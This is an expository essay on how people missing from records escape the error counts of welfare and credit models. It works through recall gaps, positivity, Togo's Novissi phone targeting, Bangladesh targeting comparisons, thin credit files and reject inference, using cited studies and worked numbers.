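# When the people an objective is meant to serve are missing from its data

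## Whom an objective serves and whom its data describe

Governments, lenders, hospitals and relief agencies increasingly use statistical models to decide whom to help. A model learns from records and scores the people who appear in them, and the organisation acts on the scores. But the people an organisation most wants to reach often leave the fewest records. A model can therefore perform well on everyone it has data about and still fail many of the people the organisation set out to help.

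In a hypothetical district of 1,000 households, 200 are poor, and the government wants to send each of those 200 a cash payment. It works from a register that omits 60 of them. A model scores every household on the register and identifies 126 of the 140 poor ones listed there. The welfare office therefore reports a recall (the share of poor households that the model finds) of 90%, but recall measured against all 200 poor households is 63%.

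| Poor households | Found | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Not on the register | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The 200 poor households are the *intended beneficiaries*, the people whose interests the programme exists to serve, whether or not its data contain them. All 1,000 households are the *target population*, because the programme determines what each of them gets, even if only by default, since a household that nobody scores receives nothing. The register is the *frame*, the list or data source through which people can enter the data. *Exclusion error* is the share of people who should receive help but do not. It equals one minus recall, so it is 10% on the office's count and 37% in the district.

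The model also needs something to predict. Officials cannot observe hardship directly, so they commonly survey some households about their spending and train a model to predict that spending from housing, schooling and possessions. The recorded spending is the *label*, the outcome the model learns to predict. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, since a family with heavy medical bills may spend a good deal and still be in want. (Fairness researchers also use "proxy" for a feature that gives away someone's sex or race, which is a separate matter.)

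Better modelling could add at most the 14 poor households that the model scored wrongly, so even a perfect model would reach only 140 out of 200, or 70%. Bah, Bazzi and colleagues (2017), in *Finding the Poor vs. Measuring their Poverty*, found a similar split in Indonesia, where the government allocates health insurance and cash from a register of about 25 million households. They matched the register to an independent survey of 5,682 households to identify poor families missing from it. Even the poorest households in the survey had only a little over a 60% chance of being registered. In the districts surveyed, registering more households mattered much more than scoring them better. Simulating a register that covered everyone cut exclusion error among the poorest tenth by about a third, while adding information on valuable assets to rank registered households better cut exclusion error by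 only two to ten percent. The survey covered six districts and only households with children or an expectant mother, so the exact figures may not hold nationally.

A short formula gives the size of the gap between reported and true recall. Chen, Li and Wu (2024), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, write the bias of an estimate as

bias = W₁ × (μ₀ − μ₁),

where W₁ is the share of the population with no chance of entering the data, μ₀ is the average among those who can enter, and μ₁ is the average among those who cannot. Let the population be the 200 poor households, and count each as 1 if the model finds it and 0 if not. Then W₁ is 60/200, or 0.3, μ₀ is 0.9 and μ₁ is 0. The bias is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percentage points, which is exactly the distance from 63% to 90%.

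### Rare, badly measured or absent

Historically underserved groups are often "underrepresented, misrepresented, or entirely missing" in health data, according to *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020). People tend to call all three problems "bias", although they need different remedies.

An *underrepresented group* has a smaller share in the data than in the target population. If the register held 5 of the district's 50 fishing families, the model would have little to learn from, but officials could register more of them. A *badly measured group* may be fully represented but have wrong values recorded, as when a clinic's files understate the illnesses of patients whom doctors seldom examined. Adding more such files would repeat the mistake. An *omitted population* cannot enter the data through the frame in use. If the district registers people only at a permanent address, families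 without one will stay off the register however long it stays open.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the harm done by rarity and by bad measurement by deliberately damaging seven well-known datasets. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, trained a model on the rest, and tested it on intact data. In most cases the gap in recall between groups barely changed. In an employment dataset it stayed at 0.05 even with the whole group removed. The clearest exception was an income dataset, where removing all the women raised the gap between the sexes from 0.08 to 0.21. Wrong labels usually did more damage. In the same income data, changing a fifth of the women's positive labels to negative produced a gap of 0.21, and changing all of them produced one of 0.55.

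Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation in training data. That is a fair reading of their results, but it does not extend to populations missing from the data entirely. The experimenters removed people from the training data but kept them in the test data, so the model scored all of them and the experimenters could count its errors. An unregistered household has no record, so the model never scores it and nobody can count the error.

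Sometimes groups are missing because of how analysts process the data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) reports that researchers surprisingly often delete small groups from their datasets or merge them into a category called "other". This kind of omission is the easiest to undo because the original file still contains those groups' records.

### Missing values and missing people

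Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains the classes using medical records. Data are *missing completely at random* when the missing values are a random subset, as if a clerk had lost some forms by accident. Data are *missing at random* when the missing values differ from the recorded ones but other recorded facts explain the whole difference, as when young people skip blood pressure checks and the file gives everyone's age. Data are *missing not at random* when a difference remains among people who are alike in everything the file records, as when doctors weigh mainly the patients who look heavy.

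Analysts cannot establish from the dataset alone that values are missing at random, because they would need the missing values to test this. They have to argue for the assumption from what they know about how the records were created.

The patients in these examples have records with a missing value, whereas the 60 households have no records at all. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish datasets that lack only some people's outcomes from datasets that lack those people's rows altogether, and treat the second case as harder. They show that when past decisions determine whose rows exist, error rates calculated in the ordinary way do not approach the true values, however much data is collected. Here, the district's register determines whose rows exist. The welfare office therefore calculated the chance that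 the model finds a poor household that is registered, but it wanted the chance for all poor households, registered or not.

*Positivity* is the condition that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being observed. Statisticians rely on it whenever they correct a lopsided sample by weighting. If one in ten households of a certain kind gets onto the register, each registered household of that kind can count as ten. Weighting fails when the chance is zero, because there is no household to weight and the formula would require dividing by zero.

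Positivity can fail by chance in a sample or by design in the population, and the data may look identical either way. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, illustrate this with a table of patients in which 15 people share a combination of traits and all 15 received a treatment. Perhaps nobody with those traits can go untreated, or perhaps one in a hundred does, in which case a group of 15 would contain no untreated person about 86% of the time. A larger sample would eventually include an untreated patient in the second case but never in the first. To know which case applies, an analyst needs outside knowledge, such as knowledge of a rule forbidding doctors to withhold the treatment.

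One standard repair that Zivich and colleagues list is to redefine the target population to exclude the people for whom positivity fails. This is honest and often sensible for a scientist who wants a sound estimate of a drug's effect. In the district, it would mean declaring that the programme serves only the registered poor, which would make the 90% figure correct but still leave 60 poor households with nothing.

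### Why need and visibility diverge

People enter records by doing things such as drawing a salary, using a phone, seeing a doctor or living at a fixed address. Poverty makes most of these less likely. *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) contrasts salaried workers, whose taxes and insurance contributions regularly create records, with people who sell food from home or work only at harvest, who may have almost none. Households without a phone have no call records, which put them at risk of exclusion from Togo's pandemic cash transfers. A sick person who cannot get to a clinic has no diagnosis, so a model trained on clinic files may wrongly predict that they are healthy. Bah and colleagues report that in Indonesia, roughly 2.6 million households dropped off the preliminary list for the register because survey staff could not find them, for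 instance after a move.

Pritadrajati found that people who received Indonesian cash transfers became less likely to move into formal jobs, and suggests they feared that a visible income would disqualify them from later help. If that is right, the programme leads some people to stay out of the records it relies on.

People in need sometimes appear in data more often than others. Bhaskaran and Smeeth point out that older patients and those with heart disease have more blood pressure readings than healthy young ones because doctors check them more often. Indonesia's register had gaps, but it included poor households far more often than rich ones because the government had searched for poor ones. Records made while searching for need tend to cover needy people better, unlike those left over from wages, purchases and phone calls, which tend to favour people with money.

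### Why more data does not close the gap

Ordinary sampling error arises by chance and shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the welfare office treats its 140 registered poor households as a random sample. Its reported recall of 90% then has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. In a district a thousand times larger, with 140,000 registered poor households, the margin falls below 0.2 points. If the same share of the poor is still off the register, the gap between reported and true recall remains 27 points, and the small margin makes the office far too confident in its figure.

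Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact identity for this:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the quantity of interest, f is the share of the population that the data cover, and σ is how much the quantity varies from person to person. For the district's poor, f is 0.7, σ is about 0.48 and ρ is about 0.85, which again gives 0.27. The number of records enters the formula only as a share of the population, so making the district and its register a thousand times larger would not change the result. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero.

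Vaccination surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic could be checked against official counts of doses, which is rare for surveys. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated first-dose uptake among American adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people was off by roughly 4 points. The panel's organisers recruited members by postal address and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none at home, so the panel could include people whom an online survey would normally omit.

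The same survey was less accurate in India, where only 40% of adults were active Facebook users. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) estimated its average error at 37 points, so about 25,000 weekly responses were no more accurate than a random sample of 2 people.

The frame can explain only part of the error in these surveys. By Yang and colleagues' figures, 87% of American adults used Facebook. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, the missing 13% could account for at most 13 of the 17 points, even if none of them had been vaccinated. The rest most likely came from which users chose to answer. An Indian telephone survey designed as a probability sample was still off by 14 points on average. Widening the frame gives more people a chance to be in the data, but some of them will still be missing.

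### Two questions

The same difficulty arises for AI systems that learn from people's judgements instead of a register. A *reward model* learns to score outputs by training on comparisons made by people or other AI systems, and developers then train another model to raise that score. An *evaluator* is anything used to judge a system's performance, such as a test set, a human auditor or an AI judge. Both depend on whose judgements or cases were collected.

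The district's 60 missing households raise two questions. The first is whether the officials wrote down the wrong objective when they asked for the poor households on the register, or had the right objective but lacked the data to meet it. If the objective was wrong, the omission was a *specification failure*, meaning that the objective as written differs from the one intended. The second is what a statistician, a reward model, an auditor or an AI judge can detect about people who appear nowhere in the available data.

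## Welfare targeting and people with no record to score

A poverty model scores a household by applying weights learned from other households to facts about that household. Research on unfair algorithms mostly concerns faulty weights. The economist Catherine Tucker introduced the term *algorithmic exclusion* for cases where the facts are missing and the model cannot return a usable score.

Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, explains the difference with a standard prediction equation,

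Y = Xβ + ε.

Here Y is the quantity officials want to know, such as a household's daily spending. X is the list of facts about that household, β is the set of weights and ε is the remaining error. Bias usually enters through β. A hiring model might favour applicants from four-year colleges over those from community colleges because unequal opportunities shaped the careers in its training data. Exclusion is a gap in X, which leaves the model with nothing to apply the weights to, even if they are perfect. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) compares this to satellite navigation in a tunnel, where the map is still accurate but the device can no longer locate the car.

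Tucker uses "exclusion" somewhat loosely. The 2023 paper defines it as the absence of a prediction but also lists inaccurate predictions among its effects, and the 2025 paper extends it to any failure or harm from insufficient input data. The narrow meaning matters most for welfare, because a household without a score, like the 60 missing from the district's register, never appears in the error count.

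Missing predictions are common even in commercial data. Tucker describes a study in which researchers asked 14 data brokers (companies that compile and sell personal profiles) for the age and gender of a panel of 35,000 internet users. One broker returned 14,342 predictions, but eight returned fewer than 600. Some people generate few records, and others have records that analysts can't link, because linking relies on names, addresses and phone numbers, and poor families change address often.

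Statisticians often fill gaps in data by *imputation*, estimating a missing value from the values present. If a file gives a household's size and village but not its roofing material, an analyst can estimate the material from similar households. Tucker points out that this does not work when the household has no row in the dataset, because the analyst has no information for identifying similar households.

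### How a proxy means test works

Where few people have payslips or tax records, governments have for decades predicted spending with a *proxy means test*. It works as follows:

1. Interviewers visit a random sample of households and record what each one consumes, along with characteristics such as family size, number of rooms, type of roof and ownership of a radio or motorcycle.
2. Analysts fit a formula that predicts spending from those characteristics: predicted spending (usually on a logarithmic scale) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each x is a characteristic and each β is its weight.
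3. Interviewers visit every household in the programme area with a short questionnaire that covers only the characteristics in the formula.
4. The office calculates each household's predicted spending, ranks households from poorest to richest, and pays from the bottom until the money runs out.

In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) built a proxy means test for Togo, in West Africa, from a national survey of 6,171 households. The interviews took about three hours each and covered more than 200 items of spending. The 12 most informative characteristics explained 48% of the variation in spending, similar to tests in Indonesia, Peru and Jamaica. A test fitted only to rural households explained 17%. So a proxy means test ranks many households wrongly even when it covers all of them.

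A household without a record drops out at step 3, when nobody visits it. Visiting every household takes time and money, and Togo had not done it when the COVID-19 pandemic began.

### Togo's Novissi programme

More than half of Togo's 8 million people were living below the international poverty line in early 2020. The latest census was from 2011 and had no data on wealth. In April 2020 the government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language), a cash programme that avoided face-to-face contact. People applied through a text menu on any mobile phone and received the money by phone. The government judged eligibility from the voter register, which gave the home location and occupation of 3.6 million adults. The programme began with informal workers around Lomé, the capital, such as street vendors, hairdressers and taxi drivers. About 510,000 people received payments, at roughly $22.50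 a month for women and $20 for men.

Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended Novissi to the countryside. They had enough money to pay 29% of the people who registered in the eligible areas, and wanted to pay the poorest.

Aiken and colleagues first chose which parts of Togo the programme would cover. They used estimates of relative wealth that other researchers had made by applying machine learning to satellite images, with one estimate for each 2.4-kilometre square of land. Aiken and colleagues averaged these estimates, weighted by population, for each of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. The programme covered the 100 poorest cantons.

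Within those cantons, the programme ranked people by their phone use. In September 2020 interviewers telephoned a sample of subscribers and completed 8,915 usable interviews about their possessions and circumstances. Aiken and colleagues applied the proxy means test to the answers to estimate each respondent's spending. They then trained a model to predict that estimate from about a thousand statistics on each person's phone use, such as where they made calls, how much they called at night and how much mobile data they used. The model could score any subscriber with recent activity, including those nobody had interviewed.

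The phone model missed 53% of the poorest 29% of subscribers in those cantons. Among the government's alternatives, paying farm workers first would have missed 59%, and paying everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) would have missed 61%. The original rule of paying informal workers would have missed 78%, more than the 70% a lottery would have missed.

These figures measure agreement with the proxy means test, since the telephone interviewers did not ask about spending. Aiken and colleagues also simulated a national programme using the earlier face-to-face survey, which did record spending. In that simulation, the phone model missed 50% of the poorest, while a rule that gave farm workers priority missed 48%. The phone model's advantage in the rural programme therefore may not carry over to other settings.

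Phone-based targeting also depended on recent data. When the model and phone records were about 18 months old, it lost nearly all the accuracy it had gained over targeting by place. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so old records would have given those people no score.

### Six filters before a payment

A poor person in one of the 100 cantons had to pass six filters to receive money, and the model was only one of them. Aiken and colleagues used separate sources to estimate how many people passed each filter. They also followed the poorest 29% of their telephone respondents through the same process.

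| Filter | Separate estimates | Poorest telephone respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Has a voter card | 87% | 99.8% |
| Rural household has a phone | 77% | All, by design |
| Has a usable phone history | 73% | All, by design |
| Tries to register | 40% | 61% |
| Completes registration | 72% | 79% |
| Model identifies as poor | 47% | 61% |
| **Passes every filter** | **7%** | **29%** |

The 7% is the product of the separate estimates (0.87 × 0.77 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07). This is too low because it treats the filters as independent, when people who passed one tended to be more likely to pass others. Almost everyone who answered the telephone survey had a voter card, and poor respondents were more likely to try to register than respondents in general. The model also found 61% of the poor people who had registered, compared with 47% of poor subscribers overall.

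The 29% is too high for the whole poor population because the interviewers took phone numbers from phone company records, so every respondent already had an active phone. Applying the two phone filters from the first column gives a rough estimate of 16%. This falls to about 10% if only people who own a phone themselves can pass, since half of rural adults did. It rises to about 21% with the study's highest figure for phone history, 97%. Phone ownership had probably grown since the survey behind these figures, but poor households are less likely than average to have a phone.

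The right-hand column also shows where poor subscribers dropped out. Of every 100, about 39 never tried to register, 13 tried and failed, and 19 registered but received too high a score. A successful registration took four attempts on average. Even an error-free model would have raised the number reached only from 29 to 47.

Tucker argues that missing data should be easy to audit, because software can log every case in which a required input is absent. In Novissi, such a log would have captured the about 27% of registrations that did not match any phone record in the months used for scoring, but it would have missed people who never registered because they had no phone or had not heard of the programme. Counting them requires another method, such as a household survey.

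### What the fairness audit covered

Aiken and colleagues audited their method for fairness by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They found small differences in accuracy between groups, but the phone model did not make women systematically more likely than men to be wrongly excluded.

For this audit, the researchers used the face-to-face survey, which included households without phones. But they could test the model only on households with phone records, which reduced the sample from 6,171 to 4,171. Of the 2,000 households left out, 1,553 had given no phone number and 447 had given a number with no activity in the records for those months.

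The missing households were poorer. Those that gave no phone number spent an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 among those that gave one. Some may have had a phone but preferred not to share the number. In rural areas, 71% of men had a phone but only 33% of women did, so a model can treat men and women with phone records equally while the programme reaches far fewer women.

Aiken and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and explain that Novissi paid people by phone, so no method of choosing recipients could have reached people without phones. That is a sound reason to leave them out when comparing methods, but it means the audit doesn't test whether the whole programme was fair. In the simulated national programme, the model found half of the poorest households among those with phone records. If it missed all 2,000 households without phone records, its recall would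 fall from 50% to roughly 34%, even if those households were no poorer than average.

### A comparison that counted the unscored

A later study, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), kept households without a score in its results. It compared several ways of choosing recipients for a GiveDirectly programme in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. The programme paid 22,000 households about $300 each and aimed to reach the poorest 21%.

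Interviewers first listed about 106,000 households in 201 randomly chosen villages. They then surveyed the spending of 5,006 households, drawn at random from 180 neighbourhoods, to establish which were poor. The researchers trained a proxy means test and a phone model on three-quarters of the surveyed households and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different random splits. They also had 12 to 25 residents of each neighbourhood meet and rank local households from poorest to richest.

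| Method | Poorest households found | Cost of screening 100,000 households | Share of the best possible gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | $177,900 | 58.5% |
| Phone records | 32% | $46,600 | 45.1% |
| Community ranking | 26% | about $252,000 | 38.8% |
| Lottery | 21% | none | 32.6% |

About 6% of households had no phone score, because they gave no number, declined to share their records or gave a number that matched nothing. The researchers ranked these households last, as if the programme would never pay them. This lowered the phone model's result only slightly. If poverty was about as common among these households as among the rest, they account for only around 6 of the 68 percentage points that the phone model missed. The model failed mostly because phone use predicted spending poorly in a small and fairly uniform area. Households without phones spent slightly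 more than average in Cox's Bazar, while Togo's unrecorded households were much poorer than the rest, so the harm a missing record does depends on who lacks one.

The last column of the table weighs accuracy against cost, since money spent on screening cannot go to households. It assumes that the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of what a household already spends, so a dollar counts eight times as much for a household that spends half as much. Visiting everyone for the proxy means test would have cut each payment from $236 to $229, but the gain in accuracy would have been worth far more than the lost $7.

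Aiken and colleagues repeated the calculation for Togo, where phone records did slightly better, achieving 68.1% of the best possible gain against 65.7% for the proxy means test. That lead is fragile because the Togo data left out households without matching phone records, which favours the phone model. By the study's own rule, an extra dollar counts about three times as much for a household with the average spending of those that gave no phone number as for one with the average spending of those that did. The paper also gives $4 as the cost of screening a household in Togo, but its total of $311,650 matches a cost of $1.25. Using the higher figure would make the proxy means test look worse and widen the phone records' lead.

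The broader finding about scale is more secure. Adding a household costs almost nothing with phone records, while every visit costs the same. In the Bangladesh data, if a visit costs $1.25, phone records are the better choice when a programme has less than $4 to spend per household screened. If a visit costs $4, the median in published research, that threshold rises to $15. The researchers estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

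### Human selection misses people too

People also make poor choices about whom to help. The neighbourhood meetings in Bangladesh did little better than a lottery, and Novissi's first rule, which officials chose without a model, would have done worse than a lottery in the countryside. Aiken and colleagues cite an earlier review in which a quarter of programmes for the poor in low-income countries gave more to richer households than to poorer ones. If the realistic alternative to a phone model is a bad rule or a neighbourhood meeting, rejecting the model because it misses people could leave more poor people without help.

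This is a strong reason to compare any model with what would replace it. In Togo in 2020, the phone model was probably the best way to rank rural subscribers. But ranking someone wrongly is a different failure from never considering them. The neighbourhood meetings in Bangladesh judged many households badly but left only 0.4% unranked, compared with 6% for the phone model. A household misjudged by its neighbours can at least dispute the decision, while someone who never entered the system may not know one was made.

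Some of the communities' apparent mistakes may also reflect a different idea of need. Communities were more likely than the phone model or the proxy means test to choose widows and widowers, and the organisers had asked them to identify households with the lowest social and economic standing rather than the lowest spending. This explains only part of the gap, because the rankings from the meetings were only slightly closer to how poor people considered themselves than to measured spending.

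### When being recorded does harm

A more basic objection is that some people are safer without a record. Tucker cites the Roma and Sinti people under Nazi persecution, many of whom survived partly because their naming customs and frequent moves made them hard to identify. Tucker adds two recent American cases. Immigration officers use a case management system, built by Palantir, that gathers extensive data on people who may be undocumented. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting body, was using housing department data to find public housing residents who lived with undocumented people. The aim was to remove the whole household, including its American citizens.

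Tucker responds by limiting the concern about exclusion to cases where a prediction would benefit the person, and by exempting people who have chosen to leave no data. Both limits are sensible in principle but hard to apply. A missing record looks the same whether a person avoided registration or never had the chance to register. The housing case also shows that a record made to provide a benefit can later be used to take it away, so people deciding whether to register have to guess how a future government will use the list.

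Even without such a threat, people may stay out of official records to keep a benefit, as some Indonesians seem to have done. Pritadrajati cites similar evidence from Uruguay, where formal employment fell after the government tied eligibility for cash transfers to registered earnings.

Programmes can reduce these risks by sharing less data. In Togo, the researchers gave the government only a list of the SIM cards that qualified for payment, and kept the poverty scores and call records to themselves. In Bangladesh, phone company staff ran the researchers' code and passed on summary statistics, so the researchers never handled the raw call records. These precautions protect information about people's calls and movements, but programmes still need a list of recipients, which is a record of who is poor.

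### What it costs to reach everyone

The most direct remedy is to visit every household. Suppose the hypothetical district, with its 1,000 households, has $20,000 to divide equally among 200 recipients. Using its incomplete register, the office pays $100 each to 126 poor households and 74 others, so $12,600 reaches the poor. If it spends $4 a household on visits, $16,000 remains and each payment falls to $80. If the model still identifies 90% of the poor, 180 poor households receive a total of $14,400. At $1.25 a visit, they would receive $16,875.

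The two approaches break even when visits cost $6 a household, or 30% of the budget, which is also the share of poor households missing from the register. If the model works equally well on newly registered households and the number of payments stays the same, visiting everyone gets more money to the poor whenever visits take up a smaller share of the budget than the share of poor households that are missing.

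By this standard, visits were easily affordable in Cox's Bazar, where they added about $131,000, or less than 3%, to the cost of a $5 million programme. They may be less affordable for a national programme. Bangladesh has 41 million households, so visiting all of them at $1.25 each would cost about $51 million. Government cash programmes there typically have budgets of $10 million to $300 million, so the visits would cost 17% of the largest budget and five times the smallest. A small national programme could share one register with others, though someone would have to keep it up to date.

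An office could also treat people without a score differently from the Bangladesh simulation, which put them last. In Togo, where households that gave no phone number were much poorer than average, paying applicants without a score could have been more accurate than refusing them. But it would also have encouraged better-off people to apply with a new SIM card, and it would not have helped people who never applied.

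Universal payment removes the need to rank people. Aiken and colleagues simulated it with a budget of $4 million and the 154,238 people who had registered for rural Novissi. Everyone would have received about $26, compared with about $89 each if only 29% received a payment. Under the same assumption about the value of a dollar, every targeting method they tried did more good than universal payment, as long as the programme chose the number and size of payments well.

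But the universal payments in this simulation cover only people already in the data. Judging by the figures for poor telephone respondents, paying everyone who registered would have raised the share reached from 29% to 47%, the same as a perfect model, because it would have removed only the last of the six filters. Dividing the $4 million among all 528,562 registered voters in the eligible cantons would have given each less than $8, and the programme would still have needed a way to pay those without phones.

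## Credit scoring, thin files and unobserved repayment

A lender can score almost anyone who has a credit file, even if the file holds only one credit card. But such a file, which lenders call a *thin file*, contains little evidence about whether the person will repay. Lenders also find out whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan.

### How much less accurate the scores are

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit files of 50 million anonymised American consumers to property records and marketing data. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Race and ethnicity were not in the files, so they inferred both from names and addresses.

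Their main measure of accuracy is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who later repaid had a better score than a randomly chosen applicant who later defaulted. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for a score that ranks everyone who repays above everyone who defaults. The curve plots the share of repayers approved against the share of defaulters approved at every possible cut-off.

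The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

Blattner and Nelson also modeled lenders' decisions, treating a credit score as the applicant's true creditworthiness plus random noise. They estimated that the standard deviation of this noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants.

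Noise can lead to refusals even when a lender treats everyone by the same rule. A lender that knows a score is unreliable should give it less weight and rely more on the average for similar applicants:

estimate = average + w × (score − average), where w = spread² / (spread² + noise²).

Suppose creditworthiness averages 50 points among some applicants, with a spread of 10, and the lender approves anyone it estimates at 55 or more. If the noise is also 10, w is 0.5, so an applicant who scores 70 gets an estimate of 60 and receives the loan. If the noise is 22, w falls to 0.17, and the same score gives an estimate of 53 and a refusal. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, the lender would approve 24% of applicants with the more reliable scores and 11% of those with the noisier ones, although both groups are equally creditworthy. (If the cut-off were below the average, noise would have the opposite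 effect and raise approvals.)

In Blattner and Nelson's estimates, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. Making credit scores equally precise for both groups would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from lenders refusing fewer people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. For low-income applicants the gain would be only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also reveal applicants whom lenders had wrongly approved.

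### Why better modelling barely helped

Lenders often hear that they should fix unequal accuracy by training a better model. Blattner and Nelson tested this advice on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using a simple statistical model and two more flexible machine learning methods. They tried two remedies:

- Training a separate model for each group, in case the same credit history predicts default differently in different groups.
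- Reweighting the training data so that each group counted equally, in case the majority had dominated the model.

Neither made a meaningful difference to the accuracy gap. The separate models used much the same variables in much the same way, so splitting the data added little. The model also had enough minority examples, since about 23% of the sample, or more than 80,000 people, belonged to minorities. In terms of Tucker's equation, the weights were already about right, but there was too little information about each person.

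Differences in the files' contents, such as the number of accounts and any past defaults, explained roughly half of the accuracy gap. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of these people had defaulted on payday loans, which ordinary credit bureaus often don't record, but adding payday-loan data did not narrow the gap. Another possibility is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. If so, even a full credit file would not make their scores as precise as everyone else's, and the 8-point gain is probably more than better data could achieve.

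These results cover only people with credit files. Americans with no credit record at all are missing from the 50 million.

### Repayment that nobody observes

Blattner and Nelson could not observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage. To measure accuracy for this group, they looked at whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years. This works only for applicants who have another debt.

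Researchers use the term *selective labels* for the general problem in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone sees. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in a lender's records. The lender approves 60 of them, and 6 of those 60 default. These facts are consistent with at least two accounts of whether the other 40 would have repaid.

| | Defaults among 60 approved | Defaults among 40 rejected, had they borrowed | Default rate for all 100 |
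|---|---|---|---|
| The rejected are like the approved | 6 | 4 | 10% |
| The rejected are much riskier | 6 | 20 | 26% |

The lender's records are the same in both rows, so no analysis of those records can determine which is true. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, express this as

μ = μ₁ + π₀ × δ.

Here μ is the default rate for all applicants with the same recorded characteristics, μ₁ is the rate among those approved, π₀ is the share rejected, and δ is the default rate among the rejected minus μ₁. The lender knows μ₁ and π₀ but not δ. In the second row δ is 0.4, so μ = 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26.

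Applicants with identical records can still differ in risk. A loan officer may have rejected some because of court judgments that never entered the dataset, or some may have declined the terms they were offered.

Without any assumption about δ, an analyst can only bound the default rate by supposing first that every rejected applicant would have repaid and then that every one would have defaulted. In the example, this gives a range of 6% to 46%. Real ranges can be much wider. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to the American online lender LendingClub. The lender issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected the other 337,277. The default rate among borrowers was 16%, but the rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%.

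If a lender has never approved anyone of a certain kind, even μ₁ is undefined for that group, and positivity fails. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this is common when experts decide, because the cases they find easiest to refuse never produce an outcome. A model can only make predictions about such people by extrapolating from others.

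Some analysts train and test only on approved borrowers. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) warns that this can be highly misleading, especially for measures of fairness. Rambachan and colleagues examined personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. Assuming δ was zero, they found that the bank's credit score appeared more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how large δ would have to be for that difference to disappear. People who know the bank's procedures can judge whether that value is plausible, though this does not settle whether the score is fair.

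### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called *reject inference*. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main methods, each of which replaces the unknown δ with an assumption.

| Method | What the analyst does | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Scores rejected applicants with a model trained on approved ones and treats the predictions as outcomes | Approved and rejected people with the same records are equally risky |
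| Reweighting | Gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected applicants | The same, and such borrowers exist |
| Parcelling | Groups rejected applicants by score and assigns each group a higher default rate than approved borrowers with that score | The analyst has chosen the right increase |
| Joint modelling of approval and default | Estimates how unrecorded factors affect both | Those factors follow a particular bell-shaped distribution |

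Most studies test these methods only on approved borrowers, so they cannot show whether the methods work for anyone else. Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare sample of loans that an online lender had approved at random. On that sample, they found that reject inference had only "modest potential" to improve credit scores. They had more success with a method for evaluating models that combines approved borrowers' outcomes with prior knowledge of how often rejected applicants default. Using it to decide how many applicants to approve raised estimated profit by about 8%. But the method requires a source for that prior knowledge, and errors in it will make the evaluation wrong.

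Other corrections rely on a *shadow variable*, a characteristic that helps predict default but has no separate influence on approval. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a 2013 study, co-written by Bücker, of a German bank that had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The original study used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address as the shadow variable, because it had almost no bearing on approval. Bücker found that it had almost no bearing on default either, as it scored 0.33 on a test of predictive strength where 10 is the usual minimum.

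None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics met both conditions. The only one that predicted default strongly enough was the credit bureau score, which the bank had also used to choose borrowers. Bücker found the same pattern in 1.8 million LendingClub applications. This is to be expected, since a competent lender will use any characteristic that predicts default when deciding whom to approve.

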